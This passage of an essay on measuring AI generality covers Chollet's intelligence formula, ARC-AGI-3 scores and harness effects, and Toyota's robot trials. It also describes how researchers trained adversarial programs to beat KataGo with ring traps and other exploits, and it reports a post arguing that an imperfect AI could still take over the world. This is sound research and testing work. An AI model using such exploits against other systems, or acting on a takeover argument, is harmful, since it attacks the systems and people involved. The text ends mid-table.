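- **ω** is the value the judge places on being able to do the task.
- **θ** is the level of skill that counts as success.
- **C** is a curriculum, meaning one particular course of practice, and **P(C)** is the probability that the system goes through it. The sum includes only the courses that lead to success, so a system that succeeds half the time gets about half the credit.
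- **GD** is generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution that neither the starting system nor the simplest program that does well in practice would supply.
- **P**, for priors, is the share of the solution that was already in the system at the start.
- **E**, for experience, is the relevant new information that the system received during practice.

Generalisation difficulty is the least obvious term, and Chollet illustrates it with points on a line. A system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if above zero". The system is then tested on a point at −0.1, which the rule labels "false" when the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one would get it right. If the shortest rule had also worked on the test, the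 generalisation difficulty would have been zero.

The formula's measure of experience includes only information that is relevant and new to the learner. If one learner needs ten steps of a course and another needs all 100, the formula counts ten steps of experience for the quick learner and 100 for the slow one.

Because the denominator adds priors to experience, two systems that always learn a certain task to the required level can get different scores, even though a test of skill after training would find no difference between them. Suppose ω and θ are 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and both systems gain 0.4 from experience. One started with priors of 0.1 and the other with 0.6, because its engineers had built in much of the answer. The first scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1, and the second scores 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5.

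Chollet defines difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them, or K, exactly. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tried to make the idea computable by restricting programs to diagrams of connected boxes that each do one job. They measured how new a task was by comparing its reference program with the most similar programs in the training set. This measure works only for tasks that people can write as such diagrams. It also doesn't count data outside that training set, and a language model may well have been trained on the task there.

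The formula is most useful as a checklist. A judge can use it to ask what the designers built in, how much practice the system had, and how different the test was from the practice.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designs and publishes the ARC-AGI series of tests, based on his definition. The first two tests consist of visual puzzles, each with its own rule. The puzzles limit experience by giving only a few examples, and limit the advantage of prior knowledge by using only ideas that people seem to have from infancy, such as objects and simple geometry.

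Models have since become very good at ARC puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). But ARC Prize suspects that some of the progress comes from training on many similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as a grid of plain numbers and used the right colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

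ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games have no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games. They also rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels.

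There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and are designed to differ from them.

The score for each level is the square of the human baseline divided by the player's number of actions:

S = (h / a)².

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, so the last level is worth a third of the total.

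The score therefore differs from the percentage of games that a model can finish. A model that finishes all five levels of a game using twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games applies to its testers as a group, since the foundation kept only games that at least two of them had finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible because the baseline leaves out testers who failed to finish.

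### How the harness changed the score

In March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.50% on the semi-private games. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

| Model | Games | What the model kept between moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | Semi-private | Its written replies | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | Its written replies and recent moves | 13.3% |
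| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Public | Its private reasoning, with older parts summarised | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Semi-private | Its written replies | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | Notes it chose to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Semi-private | Its private reasoning, with older parts summarised | 99.9% |

When OpenAI's researchers read GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, they noticed that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew beyond 175,000 characters. After the researchers changed the harness to keep the reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it, the score nearly tripled and the model produced a sixth as much text.

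OpenAI then claimed to have beaten Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but its own score of 38.3% came from easier games and a more helpful harness. Reports of Astra's launch contained a similar mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

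ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none" than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

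The higher score may show more generality or only more help, depending on what the harness adds. The foundation has published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people made, which shows no learning. A team at Duke University built a harness while working with a few of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The researchers' understanding of certain games probably accounted for much of the harness's success.

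According to ARC Prize, the Provider Adapter adds only memory and contains no strategies for the games. OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly, and restoring her memory would not give her the answers. So the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is good evidence that Astra could learn these games and that the standard harness kept it from using much of what it had learned.

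The lower score is still useful because it shows how well the model does when it has to decide for itself what to write down, and it lets a judge compare models from different companies under the same conditions. Even those conditions may suit some companies' models better than others, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning. According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but is acceptable if everyone clearly reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

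The score of the complete system is the better guide for a buyer, because that is what she would use. Someone who wants to know what the model contributes can learn more from the two scores together than from either alone.

Astra also learned efficiently by the foundation's measure. At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had wrongly expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

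But counting actions captures only part of what it takes to learn a game. The rules don't count thinking, so a model can consider thousands of possibilities before it presses a key. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they solved it. Counting actions also measures only part of the experience in Chollet's formula and leaves out the priors. Astra's training included far more text and code than anyone could read, and possibly many games like these. The foundation tries to discourage such preparation by keeping the test games secret and unlike the public ones, but it can't inspect what OpenAI used for training.

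ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and nothing changes while the player thinks, unlike in a task such as handling a struggling sheep. The result still refutes the idea that these models can only repeat solutions from their training, since Astra had to discover the rules of games its developers had not seen. Astra learned a variety of small, unfamiliar games, a much broader range than AlphaZero's three board games but much narrower than everything a person might have to learn.

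Another developer, Strands Agents, later claimed that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% using the developer's own general-purpose harness. Outside developers normally have access only to the easier public games, so this score and the model's official 30.2% may come from different sets of games. If the result holds on the private games, the model was far more capable in July than its official score suggested. With scores this close to 100%, ARC-AGI-3 is no longer useful for distinguishing between the best systems, and the foundation is planning tests of more open-ended work.

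### Uneven abilities and the common factor

All these measures can produce a single number, and some philosophers think this is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that AI systems have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman strengths with surprising weaknesses in patterns unfamiliar to people. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. They argue that any score for it depends on arbitrary choices about which goals and environments matter, and that an equally reasonable way of calculating it would give a very different result.

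The toy example of Legg and Hutter's formula supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, because a small change in weights reversed the ranking. The change in GPT-5's total when memory counts for half also supports it. But if one system does at least as well as another on every task, no set of positive weights can rank it lower. Their argument matters when each system is better than the other at something, as is usual when people and machines compete.

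They also conclude that neither a bizarre mistake on one simple task nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to establish whether a system has general ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that the problem would be less serious if a real, measurable common factor lay behind performance on many different tasks. Several statistical analyses have found one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor accounted for much of the pattern. Larger models generally scored higher on this factor. An earlier analysis of 29 models and 27 tasks by Burnell and colleagues (2023) found that three factors fitted the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

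In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) are unconvinced that a hidden trait called intelligence is needed to explain such results. They show that models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles poorly predict which answers users prefer. They would measure generality directly, as average performance over a stated distribution of tasks. This is simpler, but someone still has to choose the distribution, which again means deciding how much weight each task gets.

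They also want to measure how predictably success falls as tasks get harder. Two systems may both solve half of all tasks, but one solves the easier half while the other succeeds and fails almost at random. Their average scores would be equal, but it is much easier to know when to trust the first. Oddly, under their proposed formula, a system that solves every task up to a difficulty of 1 and none beyond it gets a generality score about 32 times as high as one that solves every task up to 10. The formula measures how abruptly success drops as difficulty rises, so a judge would also need to know what level of difficulty a system can handle.

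A common factor can exist even if every system's abilities are very uneven. Suppose three language models score 20, 30 and 40 on a vision test, and 70, 80 and 90 on a mathematics test. The scores rise together perfectly, so one number is enough to rank the models. Yet each model is 50 points better at mathematics than at vision. Ilić and Gignac's result about the differences between models is therefore compatible with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, which mostly concerns the differences between one system's abilities.

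The factor also applies only to the kind of system that researchers have sampled. Language models have similar designs and train on similar text, and the larger ones use more text and computing power, which alone could make their scores rise together. Stockfish would not fit this pattern, because it plays chess better than any human but would score zero on nearly every other test.

Even among leading language models, the order can change with the task. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports rankings for late November from Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall but fourth at building web pages, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth overall but first at web pages. The overall gap between them was only 25 points, so users would prefer Gemini's answer to Claude's about 54% of the time. When systems are this close, a single ranking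 is little help in choosing one for a particular job.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what someone is claiming.

| Claim | What to use | What the judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| It is superhuman at one task | The performance levels in the *Levels of AGI* grid | Results from the best people, under stated conditions |
| It can do most of an educated adult's mental work | An ability profile | A test of every ability, with each score reported separately |
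| One language model is generally stronger than another | A common factor | Scores on many benchmarks from many similar models |
| One learning algorithm is more general than another | A sampled version of Legg and Hutter's measure | A stated programming language and a large sample of environments |
| It learns new tasks as efficiently as people | Unfamiliar tasks with a count of attempts, as in ARC-AGI-3 | First-time human players, a description of the harness, and whatever is known about training |

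None of these tests can be used unchanged on a shearing machine, but a judge could adapt the approach in the last row. She could ask the company to have the same machine learn to trim hooves, and count how many sheep it needs to practise on before it does the job safely. She should also record how long the engineers spend on new software, grippers and training data.

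## Testing a superhuman system at the edges of its task

A system that beats every champion can still fail in a position that a beginner understands. Ordinary games rarely expose such failures. Suppose the system misplays a pattern that turns up in one ordinary game out of 100,000. A judge who watches 1,000 such games has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but an opponent who knows about the pattern can aim for it in every game.

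A judge can look for weak spots by setting up unusual situations by hand, such as a chess position that sensible players would rarely reach. She can also change the rules or surroundings slightly, ideally in a way that makes the task easier, and see whether the score falls. The most demanding method is to train an opponent solely to beat the system. Researchers have done this most thoroughly in Go.

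### The program that beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

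KataGo is a free Go program that works and learns much as AlphaZero does. It gets stronger as it examines more positions before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate that the 2022 version was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 positions per move.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary began with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It had no access to the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could run the network on any position to predict KataGo's reply. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game to KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started with early, weak versions and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

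The first adversary won by exploiting the scoring rules. It took one corner and left some stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. Under the computer rules KataGo used, territory with enemy stones in it doesn't count, so KataGo needed to capture them before the game ended. Instead it passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost, just after it had estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of games this way. These wins are close to a technicality, because human players normally agree to remove such hopeless stones. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

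They then trained a new adversary against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won by capturing stones, and it also beat the original program.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so their true rates could be ten or twelve percentage points higher or lower. Even so, more search is not a practical fix, because examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

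The adversary is bad at Go. It ranked as a novice on a public server, and a novice on the research team beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It modeled its human opponents as if they played like KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much.

### How the ring trap works

In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. On move 20, the adversary began a small square group that strong players would regard as dead, meaning it could not avoid capture. KataGo's stones gradually spread around this group until they formed a closed ring. From move 74, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding the ring.

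The ring now had enemy stones on both sides, and its liberties were running out. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved it with a simple move that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

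The rules of Go don't treat a ring differently from any other group. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like his have trouble judging ring-shaped groups, which are rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues found support for this by changing one or two stones so that the ring was no longer closed. The change made almost no difference to the score, the best move or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently.

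People can learn the trap. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. The trap also worked against another program, Leela Zero, and other players have since used it against several more. The adversary won with it only on boards of at least 12 by 12, because the trap needs room.

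### Three attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defense would hold against new adversaries, and tried two other defenses. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

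| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Giving away stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
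| Vision transformer | Ring, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row was new. KataGo gave away two stones in a position where it would need to take one back, but Go's rule against repeating an earlier position blocked the recapture. A dead enemy group then came back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

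The other attacks were all variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to answer, but a program that had learned to handle some of them still lost to new ones. The vision transformer's losses suggest that the usual type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to correct a mistake that both sides make.

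The defences did make attacks harder. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Defending against any single fixed attack also took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences. Practice against a large enough collection of attacks might therefore work, but Tseng and colleagues did not achieve this.

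### What 2025 and 2026 added

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. He started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Before the match, Shin said that winning an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that afterwards he was still not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

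Accounts of the match describe solid territorial play and a fight in the centre, but don't mention a ring trap. The match therefore shows roughly how far KataGo is ahead of the best human at normal Go, but not whether the old weakness remains. The best player in the world needed two extra stones, whereas Pelrine could give KataGo nine. The two results aren't directly comparable because the versions of KataGo were different, but the gap is so large that the style of attack must account for much of it.

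*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that uses less computation to find situations in which a game-playing program does badly, because it doesn't train an opponent. It can test many kinds of program, while the attack on KataGo was designed for programs that learn as AlphaZero did.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a test for models that generate a game one move at a time. The opponent plays only legal moves, but always picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. An illegal move is unusually clear evidence because it is indisputably a mistake. For comparison, another opponent picks legal moves at random, so the researchers can tell how many of the errors come from the first opponent's choice of moves.

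### Fortresses in chess

Stockfish has a rating of about 3700, while the human record is 2882. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is *D* points behind can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. With a gap of 818 points, this is about 0.009, or one point every 112 games. The real figure is uncertain because engines and people rarely play each other, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win.

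*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a position that Stockfish misjudges but a person can evaluate at a glance. White has extra pieces, but they can't break through. Black doesn't have to capture anything and can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Chess players call such a defensive position a fortress.

Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White, but a person can see without counting moves that it is a fortress, where nothing will ever change. Stockfish's evaluation becomes correct only when its search reaches the point where either player can claim a draw, after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The post's author also met a fortress in a chess puzzle and, after hours of work with a friend, judged it more accurately than the engine had.

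A commenter on the post gives a practical reason why the weakness has lasted. Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not won enough extra points to justify the added complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to make a slightly weaker Stockfish without this flaw.

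The author concludes that a system can defeat people without being flawless, and applies this to a conflict between people and AI. For example, an AI that was better than people at everything except the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles might still be able to take over the world. Leading models now do well on those puzzles, but the argument doesn't depend on that example.

The conclusion is right for chess but less certain elsewhere, because a flaw's importance depends on whether an opponent can create the situation that exposes it. People can rarely steer Stockfish into a fortress, and doing so usually earns only a draw, but Pelrine could form a ring in nearly every game against KataGo, and it decided the result. A program found that attack by playing a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, while people in a real conflict might not get a second attempt.

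A post about the Go results, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, makes the opposite argument, that programs are not superhuman if strong human players can beat them. Both titles leave out the conditions under which their claims hold. KataGo was superhuman against professionals who played normal Go, but not against a person who knew about the ring.

### Atari games that were easier for people

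A system that fails at a harder version of its task may fail only because the task is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making Atari video games simpler. They tested programs that had learned the original games by trial and error, each playing for 200 million frames, or more than five weeks of continuous play.

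In Pong, two players hit a ball to each other with paddles. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so a program can do well by watching that paddle instead of the ball. The researchers kept the computer's paddle still while the ball travelled towards the program. This should make no difference to a player watching the ball, but programs that had relied on the paddle did worse. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped the cars.

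About 130 people took part in a comparison on 15 games, with at least eight on each game. They practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15.

| | Change in score on the simpler versions |
|---|---|
| People | Rose on 13 games, usually by a lot; fell slightly on one and clearly on another |
| IMPALA, the best of the standard programs | Fell by more than half on 10 games |
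| Other standard programs | Fell further |

The clear drop in people's scores came in Ms. Pac-Man, where the researchers had changed the maze, though the programs' scores fell further. The researchers suggest that the players were tired or had memorised a safe route, and memorising a route would be a shortcut too.

This is strong evidence that many of the programs had learned something different from what people learn. But the researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most programs did badly on them, so the results don't show how often a random change would cause a failure. People also had 15 minutes to get used to each new version, while the programs could no longer learn. On a wider set of changes, IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average, despite a large drop.

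Programs that received a list of the objects on the screen, instead of raw pixels, coped well with changes of colour, but most of them still did badly when the game itself changed.

### Missing concepts or ordinary blind spots

These failures may occur because the systems lack concepts that people use. A Go player who understands liberties can apply the idea to a group of any shape, and someone who understands Pong watches the ball. Tseng and colleagues argue that even after training with many examples, the Go programs fail to represent the ring, a shape that amateurs learn easily.

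The other reading is that every finite player has blind spots that a determined search will find. Wang and colleagues say that KataGo was bound to have some, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. Nobody has searched for a human champion's blind spots in the same way, by practising against a frozen copy of the champion. People also make serious mistakes in winning positions. In his first game against KataGo, Shin's chance of winning had passed 99% before he made an error in one corner and lost.

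The same failure can fit both readings, so a judge needs further observations to tell them apart.

| Test | A missing concept would predict | An ordinary blind spot would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Present the same idea in new shapes | Failures continue after many examples | A few examples correct nearly all of them |
| Change a detail that doesn't matter | The evaluation changes sharply | The evaluation hardly changes |
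| Allow more time to think | Many errors remain | Errors steadily disappear |
| Make the task simpler | The system gets worse while people improve | Both improve |
| Search just as hard for human weaknesses | People resist, or recover after a loss or two | People keep falling into traps that novices can see |

For the ring, the first two tests favour the explanation that KataGo lacks a concept. Giving it more thinking time has mixed results. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake, and when it searched 500,000 positions, it found a winning move in eight of the ten. In five positions from games against a stronger version of the adversary, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion. A comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work on defences, suggests that some of the attacks work by delaying the disaster until it is too far ahead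 for the network to foresee. That would make those attacks more like Stockfish's trouble with fortresses.

Nobody has run the last test properly, and it would be hard because people remember losing. Researchers could train an adversary against a program that imitates human players, then try the adversary's tricks on real people. If strong players kept losing to tricks that beginners could see through, the ring would look much less special.

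On present evidence, KataGo probably lacks a reliable way to judge looped groups. This gap is limited to one concept, and KataGo must still have a great deal of usable knowledge about Go, since no program could beat professionals so consistently without it. Stockfish's trouble with fortresses looks more like an ordinary weakness that its developers have had little reason to fix.

### Stating the tested range

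A claim that a system is superhuman is much more useful if it comes with a description of what the testers tried. The table shows what such a description might look like for KataGo and for an imaginary shearing machine.

| What to report | KataGo in 2022 | A shearing machine |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The strongest network then available | Model and software date |
| Measure and human standard | Estimated playing strength, compared with top professionals | Whole sheep per hour and skin cuts, compared with six competition shearers |
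| Conditions | 19 by 19 board; 4,096 positions per move | Dry adult Merinos in a shed |
| How testers chose the cases | Normal play | 300 sheep picked at random from one flock |
| Attempts to cause failure | An adversary that could query the network and took 14% of KataGo's training compute | Two shearers spent two days picking the most awkward sheep they could find |
| Failures found | Lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary | Cuts on heavily wrinkled skin |
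| Not tested | Attacks of other kinds | Lambs, wet wool and other breeds |

A test with no failures can still miss a rare one if it covers too few cases. A machine that badly injures 1% of sheep has about a 5% chance of shearing 300 without an injury, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. This calculation assumes that future sheep will resemble the ones in the test. It doesn't apply when an opponent looks for the worst cases, or when a farmer's flock happens to contain many of them.

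Testers should also report how hard they tried to make the system fail and how much access they had. KataGo's users had played against it and studied its analysis for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the ring.

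## Comparing a specialist with a generalist on the same job

A farmer could buy a specialist machine that only shears sheep or a generalist robot that also mends fences. If the specialist shears better, she has to decide how much the generalist's other abilities are worth. Specialists have often lost to generalists in robotics and programming contests, although many people assume that the specialist must win.

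### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also dispute that humans are general, and they base part of their case for specialists on the no-free-lunch theorem, associated with David Wolpert and William Macready. In the theorem's version for learning, if every possible function is equally likely, all prediction rules have the same average accuracy on inputs outside the training data.

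In the smallest case there are two inputs, A and B, and the answer to each is yes or no, so there are four possible functions. A learner sees the answer for A and has to predict the answer for B.

| Answer for A | Answer for B | Rule: "same as A" | Rule: "opposite of A" | Rule: "always yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
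| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |

Every rule is right for exactly two functions. Once the learner knows the answer for A, two functions remain, and they give different answers for B, so any prediction is right for only one of them. Adding more inputs doesn't help, because half of the remaining functions still output yes for each unseen input.

The result depends on the four functions being equally likely, and in real tasks they rarely are. Suppose A and B are two sheep from one flock, and the question is whether each has wrinkled skin. If the two functions that give A and B the same answer have a probability of 40% each and the other two have 10% each, guessing that B is the same as A is right 80% of the time.

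The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to specialists, which do no better than generalists when averaged over every possible function. A learner therefore needs assumptions that suit its tasks, but these can be broad. For example, the assumption that similar inputs usually have similar outputs is useful in shearing, cooking and chess. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 forum post, calls such theorems uninteresting because nobody needs a system that does well in every environment.

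### Limited resources and shared structure

Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument, based on the limits of a system's resources. A system that devotes all its training and memory to one task can put more into it than a system that divides them among many tasks. They compare this with ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one.

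Training on one task can also make a system worse at another, an effect called negative transfer. This can happen when tasks share a network's limited capacity or require opposite changes to the same internal numbers. For example, suppose a model has one adjustable number, the best value is 1 for the first task and −1 for the second, and the error is the squared distance from the best value. Training on both tasks equally gives a value of 0 and an error of 1 on each, while two separate models would have no error.

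A network can avoid this conflict if it can detect which task it is doing and use different parts of itself for each. Some large models send different inputs to different parts. Goldfeder and colleagues reasonably call this specialisation inside the model, but the owner still has one system that does both jobs.

The argument from limited resources also assumes that practice at one task is wasted on the others. Suppose a robot has *d* demonstrations of each of *k* tasks, and a demonstration of a different task is worth a fraction *r* of a relevant one. For any one task, the robot then has the equivalent of

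d × [1 + r(k − 1)]

relevant demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations of each of 500 tasks and *r* at 1%, this comes to 599, about six times as many as a specialist gets. If *r* is −0.1%, it comes to only 50. A very small amount of overlap or interference can therefore decide which system does better, and only experiments can show which one there is.

Supporters of generalists also cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that methods that make good use of growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but reply that a system that needs little built-in knowledge of proteins can still benefit from training only on proteins. The two claims are compatible, so the bitter lesson alone doesn't settle whether a specialist or a generalist will do better.

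### Toyota's trial of robot models

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute trained a generalist on almost 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of the institute's own tasks. For each test task, they also trained a specialist from scratch on demonstrations of that task alone.

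The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and over 47,000 in simulation. Each model normally had 50 attempts at each real task and 200 at each simulated one. In the real trials, the models ran in random order, and the evaluators didn't know which one was controlling the robot. An image laid over the camera view helped them put the objects back in the same starting positions.

The researchers tested the generalist before and after fine-tuning, which is extra training on demonstrations of the test task. In this table, "clearly" means the difference was statistically significant.

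| Test tasks | Generalist without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, included in the broad training | Similar to the specialists overall | Better overall; clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks |
| The same, under changed conditions | Similar overall | Better overall; clearly better on 10 of 16 |
| Real, included in the broad training | Worse overall | Better overall; clearly better on 2 of 3 |
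| Real, new and complex | Not compared | Better overall; clearly more successful on 2 of 5 and got clearly further on 4 of 5 |

A generalist fine-tuned for the job did best, and its advantage was clearest when conditions changed. Without fine-tuning, generalists did not consistently beat the specialists.

The generalist also needed fewer demonstrations. When fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations of setting a breakfast table, it got further with the task than a specialist trained on all of them, which never set the whole table. Barreiros and colleagues report that the generalist needed three to five times less data to learn new tasks in demanding settings. By the formula above, with 500 tasks, that would make a demonstration of another task worth less than 1% of a relevant one.

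There were exceptions. When turning a cup upside down in simulation, the fine-tuned generalist succeeded only 33.5% of the time, much worse than the specialist. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot never left its starting position. After finishing the tests, the researchers also found a mistake in how they had put the training data on a common scale. This may have worsened the generalist's results without fine-tuning.

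The fine-tuned generalist and the specialist were trained on the same demonstrations of the test task, but the generalist was also trained on 1,700 hours of other tasks. The comparison is fair for someone deciding whether to use a pretrained model they can download. It doesn't show that training on varied tasks is better than training more on one task, because no specialist was trained on 1,700 hours of setting breakfast tables.

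A specialist can still come close to matching a generalist. *DexJoCo* (2026) tests robots with jointed hands on 11 simulated tasks, using 100 human demonstrations of each. The generalist π0.5, which had tidied unfamiliar bedrooms, had the highest overall success rate, but a much smaller specialist model trained from scratch did about as well.

### Programming contests

OpenAI built a specialist for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students, and then beat it with a newer generalist. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company made the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving its general model o1 extra training on programming problems. o1-ioi also followed a procedure that people had designed for the contest. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs, ranked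 the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

The later model o3 had no such procedure. OpenAI generated 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 that used the most computation. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
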